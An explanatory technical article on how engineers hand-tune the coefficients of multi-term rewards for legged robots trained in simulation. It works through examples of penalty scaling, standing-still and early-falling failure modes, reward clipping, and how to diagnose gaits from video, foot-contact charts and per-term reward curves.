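# Tuning robot reward coefficients by hand from training rollouts

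## A reward with many terms and the loop in which engineers tune it

In reward tuning, an engineer sets how much each aspect of a robot's movement counts during training. A walking robot should follow the speed its operator commands, stay upright, avoid straining its motors and put its feet down gently, but a training algorithm needs a single number to maximize. So the engineer measures each of these separately, multiplies each measurement by a coefficient and adds up the results. Then the engineer trains the robot in simulation, watches it move, changes some of the coefficients and trains it again. In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) argue that the recent successes of learned robot control depend on this tuning as well as on better algorithms.

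### Learning to walk in simulation

Reinforcement learning improves behaviour through trial and a numerical score. At each control step the robot has a state, which on flat ground consists of the positions and velocities of its body and joints. A policy, which in modern work is a neural network, turns sensor readings into motor commands, often target joint angles that a simple feedback controller converts into torques. The simulator computes the next state, and the reward function scores the step. The learning algorithm then adjusts the network so that commands followed by more reward become more likely.

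Learning of this kind takes a great deal of experience, so researchers commonly train in simulation and then move the finished policy to the real robot (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024, *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*). To train a four-legged robot with an arm, Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *FT-WBC*, ran 4,096 simulated copies in parallel for 80,000 policy updates, with each copy contributing 24 steps per update. That comes to nearly eight billion steps, or about five years of robot time at 50 commands a second.

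A rollout is one recorded run of a policy in the simulator, which the engineer can watch as a video or read as data. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a number slightly below 1. Zhong and colleagues set it to 0.99, so at 50 steps a second, a reward two seconds away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Training maximizes the expected return, not the reward at any single step, so small rewards matter more than they seem to. In a 20-second episode, the robot can collect the same small reward a thousand times.

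A training run starts from a random number, called its seed, which determines the network's initial values and the random variations that the robot encounters and tries. Two runs with the same reward but different seeds can end in different gaits, so a single trained policy is only one sample of what the reward produces.

### The weighted sum

The usual reward for a walking robot has this form:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

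Each f is a reward term, one measured quantity such as speed error, joint torque or foot slip. Each w is a coefficient, which many papers call a weight or a scale. Ishihara and colleagues show that when training maximizes the return of such a sum, the objective is the same weighted sum with each term added up over the whole episode. The algorithm maximizes only the total, so a policy can do worse on one term if it gains enough on another, and the coefficients determine how much is enough.

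A recent example is the 21-term reward in the appendix of *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about where to put cameras. The reward was used to train a humanoid to walk, reach and look. The robot is 1.2 metres tall and has 31 motorized joints, four of which aim its two cameras.

Terms like these fall into three kinds. Tracking terms pay the robot for doing what the operator commands. Penalty terms subtract reward for something unwanted, such as high torque, jerky commands or collisions. Style terms shape how the robot moves: its posture, the rhythm of its steps, the height to which it lifts its feet. By this sorting the humanoid's reward has five tracking terms, seven style terms and nine penalty terms, although the border between style and penalty is loose and Xia and colleagues use four headings of their own.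 A selection:

| Term | Kind | What it measures | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity | Tracking | Match between commanded and actual horizontal velocity, from 0 to 1 | 2.0 |
| Angular velocity | Tracking | Match between commanded and actual turning rate, from 0 to 1 | 2.5 |
| Upright | Style | How level the body is, from 0 to 1 | 1.0 |
| Feet air time | Style | Number of feet whose time off the ground lies in a set range | 0.2 |
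| Foot clearance | Style | Distance of a moving foot from a target height | −1.0 |
| Foot slip | Penalty | Squared horizontal speed of feet that touch the ground | −0.2 |
| Action rate | Penalty | Squared change from one command to the next | −0.5 |
| Self-collision | Penalty | Number of contacts between the robot's own parts | −1.0 |
| Joint torque | Penalty | Squared torque beyond half of each motor's limit | −0.002 |

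The linear velocity term is an example of a tracking term. Its formula is exp(−‖v_c − v‖²/ℓ²), where v_c is the commanded velocity and v is the actual velocity. The value is 1 when the two are equal and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows. The length ℓ sets how fast it falls. When the error equals ℓ, the value is 0.37. Engineers therefore have to choose ℓ as well as the coefficients, but a list of coefficients does not include it.

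The foot slip term illustrates the trade-off. A foot sliding at one metre per second reduces the reward for that step by 0.2, a tenth of the reward for perfect velocity tracking. If sliding the foot improves the unweighted tracking value by more than 0.1, it increases the net reward.

Anyone who copies reward coefficients from a paper also needs the exact formulas, because a coefficient's sign alone does not show whether a term encourages or discourages a behavior. Foot clearance has a negative coefficient because its formula measures a distance from the target, but its purpose is to make the robot pick up its feet. The reward table of Zhong and colleagues gives a coefficient of +4.0 both to a term for excessive contact force and to one for the speed of feet on the ground, although the accompanying description says the second term penalizes such motion. Read literally, the table would reward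 the robot for stamping and sliding, so presumably the code contains a minus sign that the table leaves out.

Some coefficients also change during training, which gives engineers more numbers to choose. On the humanoid, the penalty on abrupt arm commands grows from −0.01 to −0.5. Zhong and colleagues train their robot's legs first and add the arm later. When they add the arm, they lower the coefficient for forward speed from 1.0 to 0.7 and the one for turning from 0.5 to 0.25, and they double the penalty on wrong body posture from −5 to −10, because the robot now has to trade speed against reach.

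### The tuning loop

Ishihara and colleagues write that no systematic procedure exists for choosing reward coefficients. Engineers instead use a loop that Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, call trial-and-error reward design. They write a reward, test a learning agent with it, adjust the reward based on what the agent does, and repeat until satisfied.

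For a legged robot, the engineer starts with a set of coefficients, perhaps taken from an earlier robot or a published table, and trains a policy with them. The engineer leaves the reward alone during the run, apart from any planned schedule. The engineer then watches rollouts, perhaps at several commanded speeds, checks how each reward term changed during training, and either accepts the policy or identifies a specific problem. If the robot shuffles without lifting its feet, for example, the engineer might increase the clearance coefficient, or reduce a torque penalty that discourages lifting them, and train again. The new policy may lift its feet but lag behind the commanded speed, so the engineer revises the reward and trains once more. Sometimes the engineer also rewrites, adds or removes a term.

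*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) records a joking name for this process, "graduate student descent", a pun on gradient descent. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, uses calculus to compute the direction and relative size of the change to every parameter. Engineers have no such calculation for the reward coefficients, so they infer from how the gait looks which way to change them and guess by how much.

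Since 2023 researchers have also used language models to run this loop. The models write the reward as code, receive feedback on the trained policies and revise the code. They can restructure the reward completely, but according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, most of the rewards they write are still weighted sums, and later rounds mostly adjust coefficients. The paper gives this as the likely reason that extra rounds bring less and less improvement.

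### The reward design problem

One can state the loop as an optimization problem, provided one keeps apart two things that everyday talk of "reward" runs together. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, drew the distinction. The reward is the signal from which an agent learns. The fitness is the score by which somebody outside judges how well the agent did. They defined the optimal reward as the one that leads to the highest expected fitness. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, one of the systems in which a language model writes the reward, use a later version of this definition, which they credit to a 2010 paper by Singh and colleagues and call the reward design problem. In simplified notation:

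R⋆ = argmax over R of E[F(A(R))]

R is a candidate reward. A is the whole training procedure, which takes a reward and delivers a trained policy. F judges that policy and returns a score. E is the average over the luck of training, including the seed. The best reward, R⋆, is the one whose trained policies receive the highest average score from F. (The 2009 version scores everything the agent does while it learns. For a robot trained in simulation only the finished policy matters, since nobody minds how often the simulated copies fell over.)

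Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a small artificial problem, not on a robot. An agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its fitness rises by one for each step on which it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 different rewards. The best one gave the agent −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, so it rewarded drinking, which fitness does not. Fitness peaked at this difference of 0.04, and some rewards that favored avoiding thirst more strongly kept the agent from getting thirsty but lowered its fitness.

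When an engineer tunes a walking robot's reward by hand and keeps the list of terms fixed, choosing R means choosing the coefficients w₁ to wₙ. For the humanoid above, this is a search in 21 dimensions, and testing each point takes at least one training run. F is the engineer's judgement of whether a policy is acceptable. Nobody has written it down as a formula, and the engineer can apply it only to a policy that already exists. Knox and colleagues report, from experience rather than a count, that designers often evaluate a reward by judging the trained policies subjectively and considering how the reward may have caused whatever they dislike.

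Engineers need that reflection because a score alone doesn't show them what to change. Ma and colleagues had the same problem with their automated system. A fitness score doesn't show why a reward succeeded or failed, so they also give the language model the values of each reward term at several points during training. A human engineer gets a similar diagnosis from the video and the training curves.

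The formula includes A, so the best coefficients are the best for a particular learning algorithm, simulator and length of training, and changing any of these can move the optimum. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) demonstrated such a dependence on the learning algorithm and its settings in a gridworld. The formula also doesn't require R⋆ to resemble F, as Singh and colleagues explicitly note about their optimal rewards. This is hard to square with the standard textbook advice, quoted by Booth and colleagues, that a designer should use reward to specify what the agent is to achieve and not how. Style terms specify how the robot should move. A foot clearance coefficient of −1.0 may mean that the engineer cares about foot height, or it may be there only because a policy trained with that value walked acceptably.

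### How common the practice is

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 people who design rewards for reinforcement learning, and 92% of them had used trial and error for their most recent reward. Half had designed that reward for a robotics task, so the figure is relevant to robotics, but the sample is small and the survey did not look at walking robots specifically.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and wrote to ten of the research teams for details. Eight teams described how they had developed their reward, and all eight had started from a weighted sum, then adjusted the coefficients or terms by hand until the algorithm learned a policy that satisfied them. Knox and colleagues suspect that when a paper presents a reward without explaining where it came from, the reward was usually developed the same way.

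Neither survey was about legged robotics, and more recent work isn't much closer to it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) reports a study that tested a tool for comparing rewards by having 11 practitioners choose between rewards in a version of the hungry-and-thirsty gridworld. Ishihara and colleagues, who build and train walking robots, believe that a significant amount of trial and error may lie behind the field's successes and that papers often leave it out, but they give no count.

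## What one coefficient contributes to the total reward

A term's influence on training depends on both its coefficient and the size of the term itself, which varies with the robot, the units and the exact formula. The product of the two is the weighted contribution, the amount the term adds to or subtracts from the total reward at a step.

A torque coefficient means little without the size of the torques it penalizes. *Around the World* (Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong, 2026) uses −10 for a four-legged robot weighing 270 grams. *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards* (Wang, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025) uses −0.00001, a millionth of that, for a much larger robot. The small robot's penalty is based on squared torque, and the squares are tiny because its simulated motors cannot exceed 0.228 newton-metres. If each of its eight motors exerts 0.05 newton-metres,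 the penalty is 10 × 8 × 0.05² = 0.2, while perfect speed tracking earns 3.0. With the same formula and coefficient, the larger robot's penalty would be 1,080 per step if each of its twelve driven joints exerted 3 newton-metres.

### A published table in weighted contributions

Wang and colleagues use coefficients that range in size from 2.0 down to 0.0000001. The example below applies their coefficients and formulas to an invented motion. The value 0.25, which divides the squared speed error, is also invented.

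| Term | Coefficient | Assumed motion | Value of term as printed | Weighted contribution | If the norm were squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | 1.5 | Error of 0.2 m/s | 0.85 | +1.28 | (already squared) |
| Vertical velocity | −2.0 | 0.1 m/s | 0.01 | −0.02 | (already squared) |
| Torque | −0.00001 | 3 N·m in each of 12 joints | 10.4 | −0.0001 | −0.001 |
| Joint acceleration | −0.0000001 | 50 rad/s² in each joint | 173 | −0.00002 | −0.003 |
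| Change of command | −0.01 | 0.2 in each joint | 0.69 | −0.007 | −0.005 |

The last column matters because Wang and colleagues print the last three terms as plain norms (the square root of the sum of squares over the joints), while most comparable tables use the sum of squares. Squaring makes the acceleration penalty 173 times larger here, but it shrinks the penalty on command changes because that norm is below 1. As printed, the torque penalty would stay under 0.0004 even with all twelve motors at their stall torque of 10.6 newton-metres. Either their table is missing a square or the torque term has practically no effect on the gait.

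*Bridge the Gap* (2025), another paper on four-legged walking, penalizes the squared norm of the torques with a coefficient of 0.0002. This coefficient is 20 times that of Wang and colleagues, but the penalty for the same assumed motion is about 200 times theirs. The same table gives the smoothness term as the squared rate of change of the commands, with a coefficient of 0.01. At 50 commands a second, a change of 0.2 per command is a rate of 10 per second. If the table is read literally, the penalty for twelve joints changing at that rate would be 12 per step, six times the reward for perfect speed tracking. The code presumably uses the plain difference between commands. Calculating a term's weighted contribution is a quick way to catch such discrepancies.

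A factor can also be part of another term. Vertical velocity has a factor of 2 in both *Bridge the Gap* and the reward table of *MPC-Injection* (2026), but in *MPC-Injection* the factor is in the exponent of the speed-tracking term, whose coefficient is 4.0. A robot that bounces at 0.1 m/s while otherwise tracking perfectly loses 0.31 of reward per step under that formula and 0.02 under the one in *Bridge the Gap*.

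Large coefficients often belong to quantities measured in metres, and small ones to forces. The largest coefficient that Zhong and colleagues use for walking, −30, multiplies the squared error in foot height. If both feet swing 5 centimetres too low, the reward falls by 0.15. For its Asimov robot, Menlo's *Reward Design* lists a coefficient of −0.0005 on foot contact forces above about 350 newtons, but doesn't give the penalty's formula. A landing at 450 newtons would reduce the reward by 0.05 if the penalty is proportional to the excess force. If the penalty grows with the square of the excess, the reduction would be 5, which is five times the base reward for perfect speed tracking.

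Some terms are zero at most time steps. In LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, the guide to an extension of the legged-robot training code legged_gym, the air-time term applies only when a foot lands. It equals the time the foot spent in the air minus 0.3 seconds, so a swing of 0.4 seconds gives 0.1, a swing of 0.2 seconds gives -0.1, and a foot that never leaves the ground gives zero. With a positive coefficient, this term penalizes short steps relative to no steps, and raising the coefficient increases the penalty. That may explain a report from a user of Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's robot-training software, in the discussion *How to tune feet_air_time weight for reward*. The user's robot moved acceptably without an air-time reward but never learned to step with one, even at a higher coefficient. Lowering the threshold did not help either, so this may not be the full explanation.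 Flores Alvarez and colleagues avoid the problem by counting only the time above their threshold.

An engineer does not have to guess these sizes for long. LeggedGym-Ex adds up each term's weighted contribution over the episode and logs it.

### How large a penalty has to be

Training responds to differences between totals. A penalty changes the gait only if avoiding it gains more than the avoidance costs elsewhere. Consider another invented example, with a command of 1 m/s and a coefficient of 1.5 for speed tracking. A jerky gait misses the commanded speed by 0.05 m/s and changes each of twelve joint commands by 0.2 per step. A smoother gait misses the speed by 0.1 m/s and changes each command by 0.1. If c is the coefficient on the summed squared changes, the totals per step are:

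- jerky gait: 1.485 − 0.48c
- smooth gait: 1.441 − 0.12c
- standing still: 0.027

When c is below about 0.12, the jerky gait has the highest total reward because the penalty is too small to outweigh its other rewards. Between there and about 11.8, the smooth gait has the highest total, which is what the engineer wanted. Above that, standing still earns the most. A real robot has many gaits between these, so as c increased it would probably slow down or shorten its steps before it stopped.

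The lower limit on c depends on how much worse the smooth gait tracks the speed. If it tracked the speed as well as the jerky one, any c above zero would give it the higher total reward. Even a coefficient as small as 0.01, which Zhong and colleagues use for this term, can determine which of two gaits earns more reward when they are otherwise about equally good.

LeggedGym-Ex gives typical ranges of −0.001 to −0.1 for smoothness penalties and −0.0001 to −0.01 for energy penalties, and advises starting small and tuning from there. These ranges are meant for the formulas in its code and robots of ordinary size. The 270-gram robot's coefficients, −1.0 for command changes and −10 for torque, are far outside them.

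### When standing still earns more than walking

A robot that stands still avoids most penalties on movement, and it still collects part of the tracking reward. With a tracking reward of w·exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the speed error in metres per second, the arithmetic is:

| Commanded speed | Standing still earns | Perfect walking earns in addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.02w | 0.98w |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.37w | 0.63w |
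| 0.3 m/s | 0.70w | 0.30w |
| 0.15 m/s | 0.91w | 0.09w |

The last column shows how much more penalty walking can incur than standing before standing has the higher total reward. At 0.3 m/s this limit is 0.30w, however well the robot could walk. In the two-gait example, reducing the command from 1 m/s to 0.3 m/s lowers the upper limit on c from 11.8 to 3.3. The same coefficients can therefore produce a policy that walks on fast commands and stands still on slow ones, and an engineer who watches only the fast rollouts will miss this.

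The number that divides the squared error affects how much more walking earns than standing as much as any coefficient does. Flores Alvarez and colleagues, who test their small robot at 0.15 m/s, divide by 0.005, so a motionless robot earns 1% of the speed reward instead of the 91% it would earn with a divisor of 0.25. Zhong and colleagues print the divisor as σ² and give σ as 0.25. Taken literally, that makes the divisor 0.0625, and perfect walking at 0.3 m/s earns 0.76w more than standing. If the divisor is really 0.25, as in several of the other tables, the difference is 0.30w.

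*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes agents that neglected the speed reward and learned to stand still, because standing satisfied several penalty terms at once. In an Isaac Lab discussion titled *Legged robots stand still despite the rewards of tracking linear and angular velocities*, the first person to reply suggested that the penalty for moving might be too high relative to the task reward. That was a guess. The user had changed only the robot, but that is enough to change the size of every term.

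A policy can also get stuck standing when walking would give far more reward. Under a 1 m/s command, speeding up from rest to 0.1 m/s raises the tracking reward by only 0.02w, because the exponential is nearly flat so far from the target, while the penalties for moving apply immediately. A learner that improves by small changes may never reach the gaits whose tracking reward would outweigh those penalties. To address this, training for the Solo12 robot multiplied all penalties by a factor that rises slowly from zero to one, so that the robot first learns to follow the command in any manner and then refines its gait. *Behavior evolution-inspired approach to walking gait reinforcement training for quadruped robots* (2024) reports a similar factor, also meant to prevent standing still. Once the factor reaches one, however, the budget in the table applies again, and standing is the better choice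 if the full penalties exceed it.

Other designs change what the robot is rewarded for. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) adds a bonus for advancing within a loose band around the commanded pace, so that a robot can slow down to climb without losing the bonus. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) drops speed tracking and rewards the robot for being at a target location at the end of the episode. The robot then has no speed reward to trade against its penalties at each step. But walking still incurs larger penalties than waiting, and discounting makes later penalties count for less, so the robot gains by putting off the walk. Because the main reward comes only at the end of an episode, the paper also rewards any movement in the right direction early in training.

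### When falling early earns more than staying up

Simulators usually end an episode when the robot falls, and the robot receives no penalties after that. If the total reward is negative at each step, a short episode therefore has a higher return than a long one.

Suppose a robot loses 0.5 per step at 50 steps a second, with a discount factor of 0.99. Staying up for 20 seconds gives a return of about −50. Falling after a fifth of a second gives −4.8, or −19 if the robot thrashes so violently as it falls that it loses 2 per step. Standing still would give a higher return than any of these if its penalty per step is close to zero, but at the start of training the policy's motions are close to random and the robot can't stand yet, so it finds falling much more easily.

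The symptom is a reward that rises while episodes get shorter. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Train Custom Robot Dog with RL Locomotio*, a user with a home-built robot reported that the reward started very low and rose to around zero, while the episode length fell almost to nothing because the robot flailed until it touched the ground and the simulator reset it. A fault in the robot model could also make the robot fall immediately, so this pattern is consistent with the calculation but doesn't prove it.

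One defence is a penalty for the fall itself. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (Yi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard Isaac Lab tasks for two humanoids include a large termination penalty to discourage falling. The penalty must exceed the total future loss that the robot escapes by falling. In the example, with a discount factor of 0.99, that total is 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, a hundred times the loss per step. The typical range that LeggedGym-Ex gives, −1 to −10, would offset a steady loss of only 0.01 to 0.1 per step. The robot incurs the termination penalty only once, so ten steps of perfect tracking with a coefficient of 1.0 make up for a penalty of −10. The penalty should also apply only to falls, and the function in Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* leaves out episodes that end because time has run out.

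A reward for each step survived also discourages falling. Flores Alvarez and colleagues give 0.2 per step, which by the same calculation makes staying up worth as much as avoiding a fall penalty of 20. The robot also receives this reward for standing still, so it does nothing to get the robot walking.

### Clipping the total at zero

LeggedGym-Ex can also replace a negative total with zero after adding up the weighted contributions. This option, only_positive_rewards, is on by default in LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config*. The clipped total is never negative, so the robot never gains reward by ending the episode. The code keeps the termination penalty out of the clipped sum, where clipping would erase most of it.

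Clipping the total reward at zero makes penalties ineffective wherever they outweigh the positive terms. A robot that earns 0.03 for tracking and incurs 0.5 in penalties receives zero. If it halves the penalties, it still receives zero, so the reward doesn't reflect the improvement. This is most likely early in training, when the robot tracks badly and moves wildly.

Clipping each step's total at zero also limits how much a penalty can lower the reward. Suppose a robot earns 1.28 for tracking and makes two forbidden contacts at a coefficient of −5 each. Its total is −8.72 without the clip and 0 with it, so the robot loses only the 1.28, and doubling the coefficient would change nothing on that step. The robot can also gain by concentrating its faults. Over ten steps that earn 1.28 each, penalties totaling 3 leave 9.8 if they are spread evenly but 11.5 if they all fall on one step, so one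 violent jerk lowers the total less than mild roughness throughout. If raising a collision coefficient has no effect, the clip may be the reason.

The robot can still end up standing still, because doing so keeps its small positive total. If anything, clipping makes standing more attractive relative to a clumsy first attempt at walking, which earns zero.

### Why totals from different coefficients are not comparable

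Total rewards from runs with different coefficients can't be compared directly, because changing the coefficients changes the scale of the reward. Doubling every coefficient doubles the return of a policy that moves exactly as before. Training software can also rescale the coefficients internally. LeggedGym-Ex multiplies each coefficient by the length of a time step. Zhong and colleagues multiply theirs by the simulator's step of 0.005 seconds, although the robot receives a command only every 0.02 seconds. The same motion would have scored four times as much if they had used the longer interval.

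Comparing total rewards across coefficient settings is also biased toward small penalties. In the two-gait example, suppose the engineer raises c from 0.1 to 0.5. Training then favors the smooth gait, with a total of 1.381 per step, over the jerky gait it favored at 0.1, which had a total of 1.437. The robot now moves as the engineer wanted, but its reward is lower. Raising a penalty coefficient can never raise the best total that a policy can reach, so an engineer who chose coefficients by total reward would end up removing all the penalties.

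Scoring both policies with one fixed set of coefficients compares them fairly by that set's standard, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean success at the task. Yi and colleagues saw this in a manipulation experiment rather than on a walking robot. With the reward unchanged, the share of successful lifts fell during training while the return stayed relatively high, because the policy had learned to grasp the object and hover without completing the lift.

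Measurements in physical units allow a comparison between policies trained with different rewards. Wang and colleagues tested whether an extra reward for absorbing impacts makes a robot walk more efficiently. That term is never negative, so adding it would raise the total reward even if the gait stayed the same. They compared the policies on velocity errors and on cost of transport, a standard measure of the energy a robot uses to cover a distance. At 1 m/s on flat ground, adding the term to the hand-made reward lowered the policy's cost of transport from 1.08 to 0.96.

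## Judging a gait from video and training curves

To decide whether a policy is good enough, the engineer examines the motion using video, charts of when each foot touches the ground, curves of the separate reward terms, and measurements such as speed error or torque. Each of these misses faults that another one shows. The engineer can't base the decision on the total reward, because it changes with the coefficients even when the gait stays the same.

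### Video

A simulator that trains thousands of copies of a robot can also show a few dozen of them side by side, each following its own command. Within seconds, the engineer can spot faults that the reward has no term for, such as a limp or a stiffly outstretched arm, and see how common they are. A stumble by one robot in fifty may be due to a rare bump or push, but if all fifty drag the same hind foot, the cause is something they have in common.

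Viewing every copy at once can also reveal faults in the simulated scene. In *The art of robot reinforcement learning* (2026), Elle Miller describes trouble training a robot to pick up an object using camera images. A plot of the images from all 512 copies showed that some looked drastically different from the rest. Extending the ground plane fixed the problem without any change to the reward.

A viewer can hardly tell 0.9 m/s from 1.0 m/s in a video and cannot see torque at all. Video can also make fast vibration look slow. A policy that issues 50 commands a second can shake a joint back and forth 25 times a second, but in a video with 30 frames a second the joint appears to wobble only 5 times a second. Rendering more frames per second and playing them in slow motion shows the actual vibration.

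### Foot-contact patterns

A foot-contact chart has one row per foot, with time running left to right and a bar whenever the foot is on the ground. In a four-legged trot, the bars of diagonally opposite feet line up, while in a pace, the bars of feet on the same side line up. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), which replaces most penalty terms with limits in physical units, uses these charts to compare the gaits that a small four-legged robot learned under different limits.

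Some faults that are hard to see at full speed are obvious in the chart. When a two-legged robot hops, both rows go blank together. A limp appears as bars of unequal length, and a foot that chatters against the floor leaves a series of tiny gaps.

But the chart doesn't show foot height or sliding. A foot that skims a millimetre above the floor leaves the same gap as one that swings ten centimetres high, and a sliding foot leaves the same bar as a planted one. A regular pattern is also weaker evidence of a good gait when the reward function directly rewards that pattern. *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025) trains a trot by penalizing differences in contact time and air time between diagonal feet. With a term like that, a regular chart shows that the policy has learned to satisfy the term, but the engineer still has to check the rest of the gait.

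### Curves of each term's contribution

Elle Miller calls the breakdown of the return into its reward terms the "primary debugging tool". If the return has stopped rising, the breakdown may show that the policy is collecting an energy bonus without doing the task.

A reward term may be broken if its curve stays at zero throughout training. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhySA*, moved a reward from a generic simulated humanoid to the Unitree G1, a smaller commercial one. The reward included a bonus for staying up, which the robot received only while its body was at least 1.1 metres high. The G1 stands at 0.793 metres, so it could never earn the bonus. Video alone would have shown that the robot was bad at staying up, but not that the bonus was out of reach.

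The curves need careful reading because they often show sums over a whole episode. If the robot starts falling halfway through each episode, its torque penalty halves even though it moves no more gently. Longer episodes can likewise hide an improvement. In the main experiment of Fu and colleagues, the robot used 43% less mechanical power than under a competing method, but its episodes were 57% longer, so its work per episode was only 13% lower.

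Exploration also distorts the curves. During training, the algorithm adds random noise to the commands so that the policy tries new motions. Suppose the noise in each of twelve joint commands has a standard deviation of 0.2 and is independent from step to step. The summed squared change from one command to the next then averages 12 × 2 × 0.2² = 0.96, even if the policy's own command never changes. That is twice the value for the jerky gait in the earlier example. The smoothness curve can therefore improve just because the noise shrinks. Elle Miller avoids this by setting aside 100 simulated copies that run the policy without noise.

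Elle Miller also plots the minimum, median and maximum return, because averages hide the worst cases. If the minimum stays at zero while the mean rises, the random variations may be too extreme for some copies.

### Physical measures

An engineer can judge foot speed and ground clearance without knowing the reward. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* reports that the feet of Raibo, a four-legged robot, moved at 0.15 m/s during ground contact, under the limit of 0.2, and cleared the ground by 11 centimetres, above the required 7.

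Even these numbers depend on simulator settings, so a change of settings can look like a much rougher gait. When Fu and colleagues retrained their humanoid with a coarser physics time step but the same number of commands per second, the measured joint acceleration rose almost fivefold. They attribute this to contact spikes that finer steps smooth out.

A single measure can also improve in a way the engineer didn't intend. In the same work, joint acceleration fell partly because the policy concentrated its movement in a few joints and held the others nearly still. Joint speeds dropped by 35%, while torque rose by 6%. The engineer would need to watch the video to tell whether the resulting gait is calm or stiff.

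Tests on hardware reveal faults that don't appear in simulation. In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) commanded Digit, a human-sized robot, to walk at 1 m/s for ten seconds and measured the distance. Their policy averaged 1.13 m/s, although in simulation it had walked slightly slower than commanded. They also used a weight on a rope to pull the standing robot for a set time. In some sideways tests the robot withstood a stronger pull but fell under a weaker one, so a video of one successful recovery would have misrepresented its stability.

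Real robots offer fewer measurements than simulated ones. For about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* checked only joint angles, speeds and torques, which the robot's sensors measure directly.

### From a symptom to a coefficient

Papers often state what a style or penalty term is meant to prevent, so an engineer who sees a fault can look for the term that addresses it. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) explains its humanoid gait terms by what they are meant to prevent. *Mind Your Steps* (2026), on precise foot placement, lists terms for body height and smooth commands. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) uses style terms against stomping, slipping feet, jumping gaits and tilted bodies. It adds a penalty on joint motion during standing only in a second stage of training, once the robot can walk.

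The table combines such statements with the calculations in the previous section. Entries without a named source are inferences from how the reward terms work.

| Symptom | Coefficients to try | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Dragging or shuffling feet | Raise foot clearance (Zhong and colleagues) or air time (*Multi-Domain Motion Embedding*); lower the torque penalty | An air-time threshold longer than the robot's steps |
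| Trembling joints | Raise the penalty on command changes (*Mind Your Steps*) or joint acceleration | The learning algorithm; joint controllers that are too stiff |
| Crouching | Raise the body-height term (van Marum and colleagues) | A target height copied from another robot; joint controllers too soft to hold the body up |
| Splayed legs | Raise the penalty on a wide stance (*Multi-Domain Motion Embedding*), or limit the hip angle (*Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*) | Strong pushes during training, which make a wide stance safer |
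| Hopping | Add or raise a reward for single-foot contact, or for steady body height (van Marum and colleagues) | The amount of exploration noise (van Marum and colleagues) |
| Very quick steps | Raise the air-time term (van Marum and colleagues) | Training that has settled on a poor gait and cannot leave it |
| Standing still | Lower the movement penalties or phase them in; make speed tracking stricter | Too many slow commands; too little exploration |

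The judgement behind a number can be informal. For the hip-angle entry, the researchers set the humanoid Atlas's permitted hip angles by hand to keep it from spreading its legs too far, after watching online videos of the robot.

The evidence for phasing in penalties is indirect. *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* starts its penalty and style terms at zero and increases them over the first 10,000 training steps, but the stated purpose is faster convergence. The work on the Solo12 robot supports the practice more directly, because its agents learned to stand still.

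### Why one video does not settle the cause

Hopping shows how hard it is to infer a fault's cause from its symptom. When van Marum and colleagues rewarded only the commanded velocity and orientation, the robot jumped along with both feet, which satisfied every term. They then found five changes that were each enough to produce walking: a reward for body height, rewards and inputs tied to a clock, a different amount of exploration noise, a reward for changes in foot contact, and a reward for touching the ground with one foot. They chose the last because it was the most reliable and needed no tuning. But an engineer watching the hopping robot could have chosen any of the five, including the change in exploration noise, which leaves the reward as it was.

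Van Marum and colleagues also had to add style terms for the feet, arms and body. They write that they don't know why the simpler reward failed to produce these features. Its terms may have been inadequate, or the learning algorithm may have failed to maximize them properly, and the same video is compatible with both explanations.

In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained the G1 humanoid with the same reward under two algorithms: PPO, the usual choice for walking robots, and their own FastTD3, which reuses stored experience. With PPO the robot walked naturally, but with FastTD3 it jerked its arms so abruptly that they considered the gait unfit for a real robot. Stronger penalties gave FastTD3 a smooth gait, but with those same penalties PPO learned slowly and produced a robot that walked too slowly. So if raising a coefficient cures a symptom, that doesn't prove the old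 value was wrong, because the new value may be compensating for something else, such as the choice of algorithm.

The learning algorithm's settings can cause a failure that looks like a bad reward. Elle Miller struggled for weeks with a basic task, changing reward functions because tuning the settings seemed like too much effort. A systematic search over the settings showed that they had been the problem. Miller works mainly on manipulation, where smooth motion is also hard to get. Lowering joint-speed limits, averaging successive commands and adding reward penalties all gave mixed results, and the limits or penalties could stop the robot from exploring.

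A robot can also respond poorly to disturbances because of the ones it was trained on, and raising a stability coefficient doesn't address that cause. Digit responded unevenly to pulls, and Van Marum and colleagues traced this to their simulated pushes, which were strong but lasted only a fiftieth of a second. When they retrained with weaker, longer pushes and the same reward, the new policy withstood every pull in the test.

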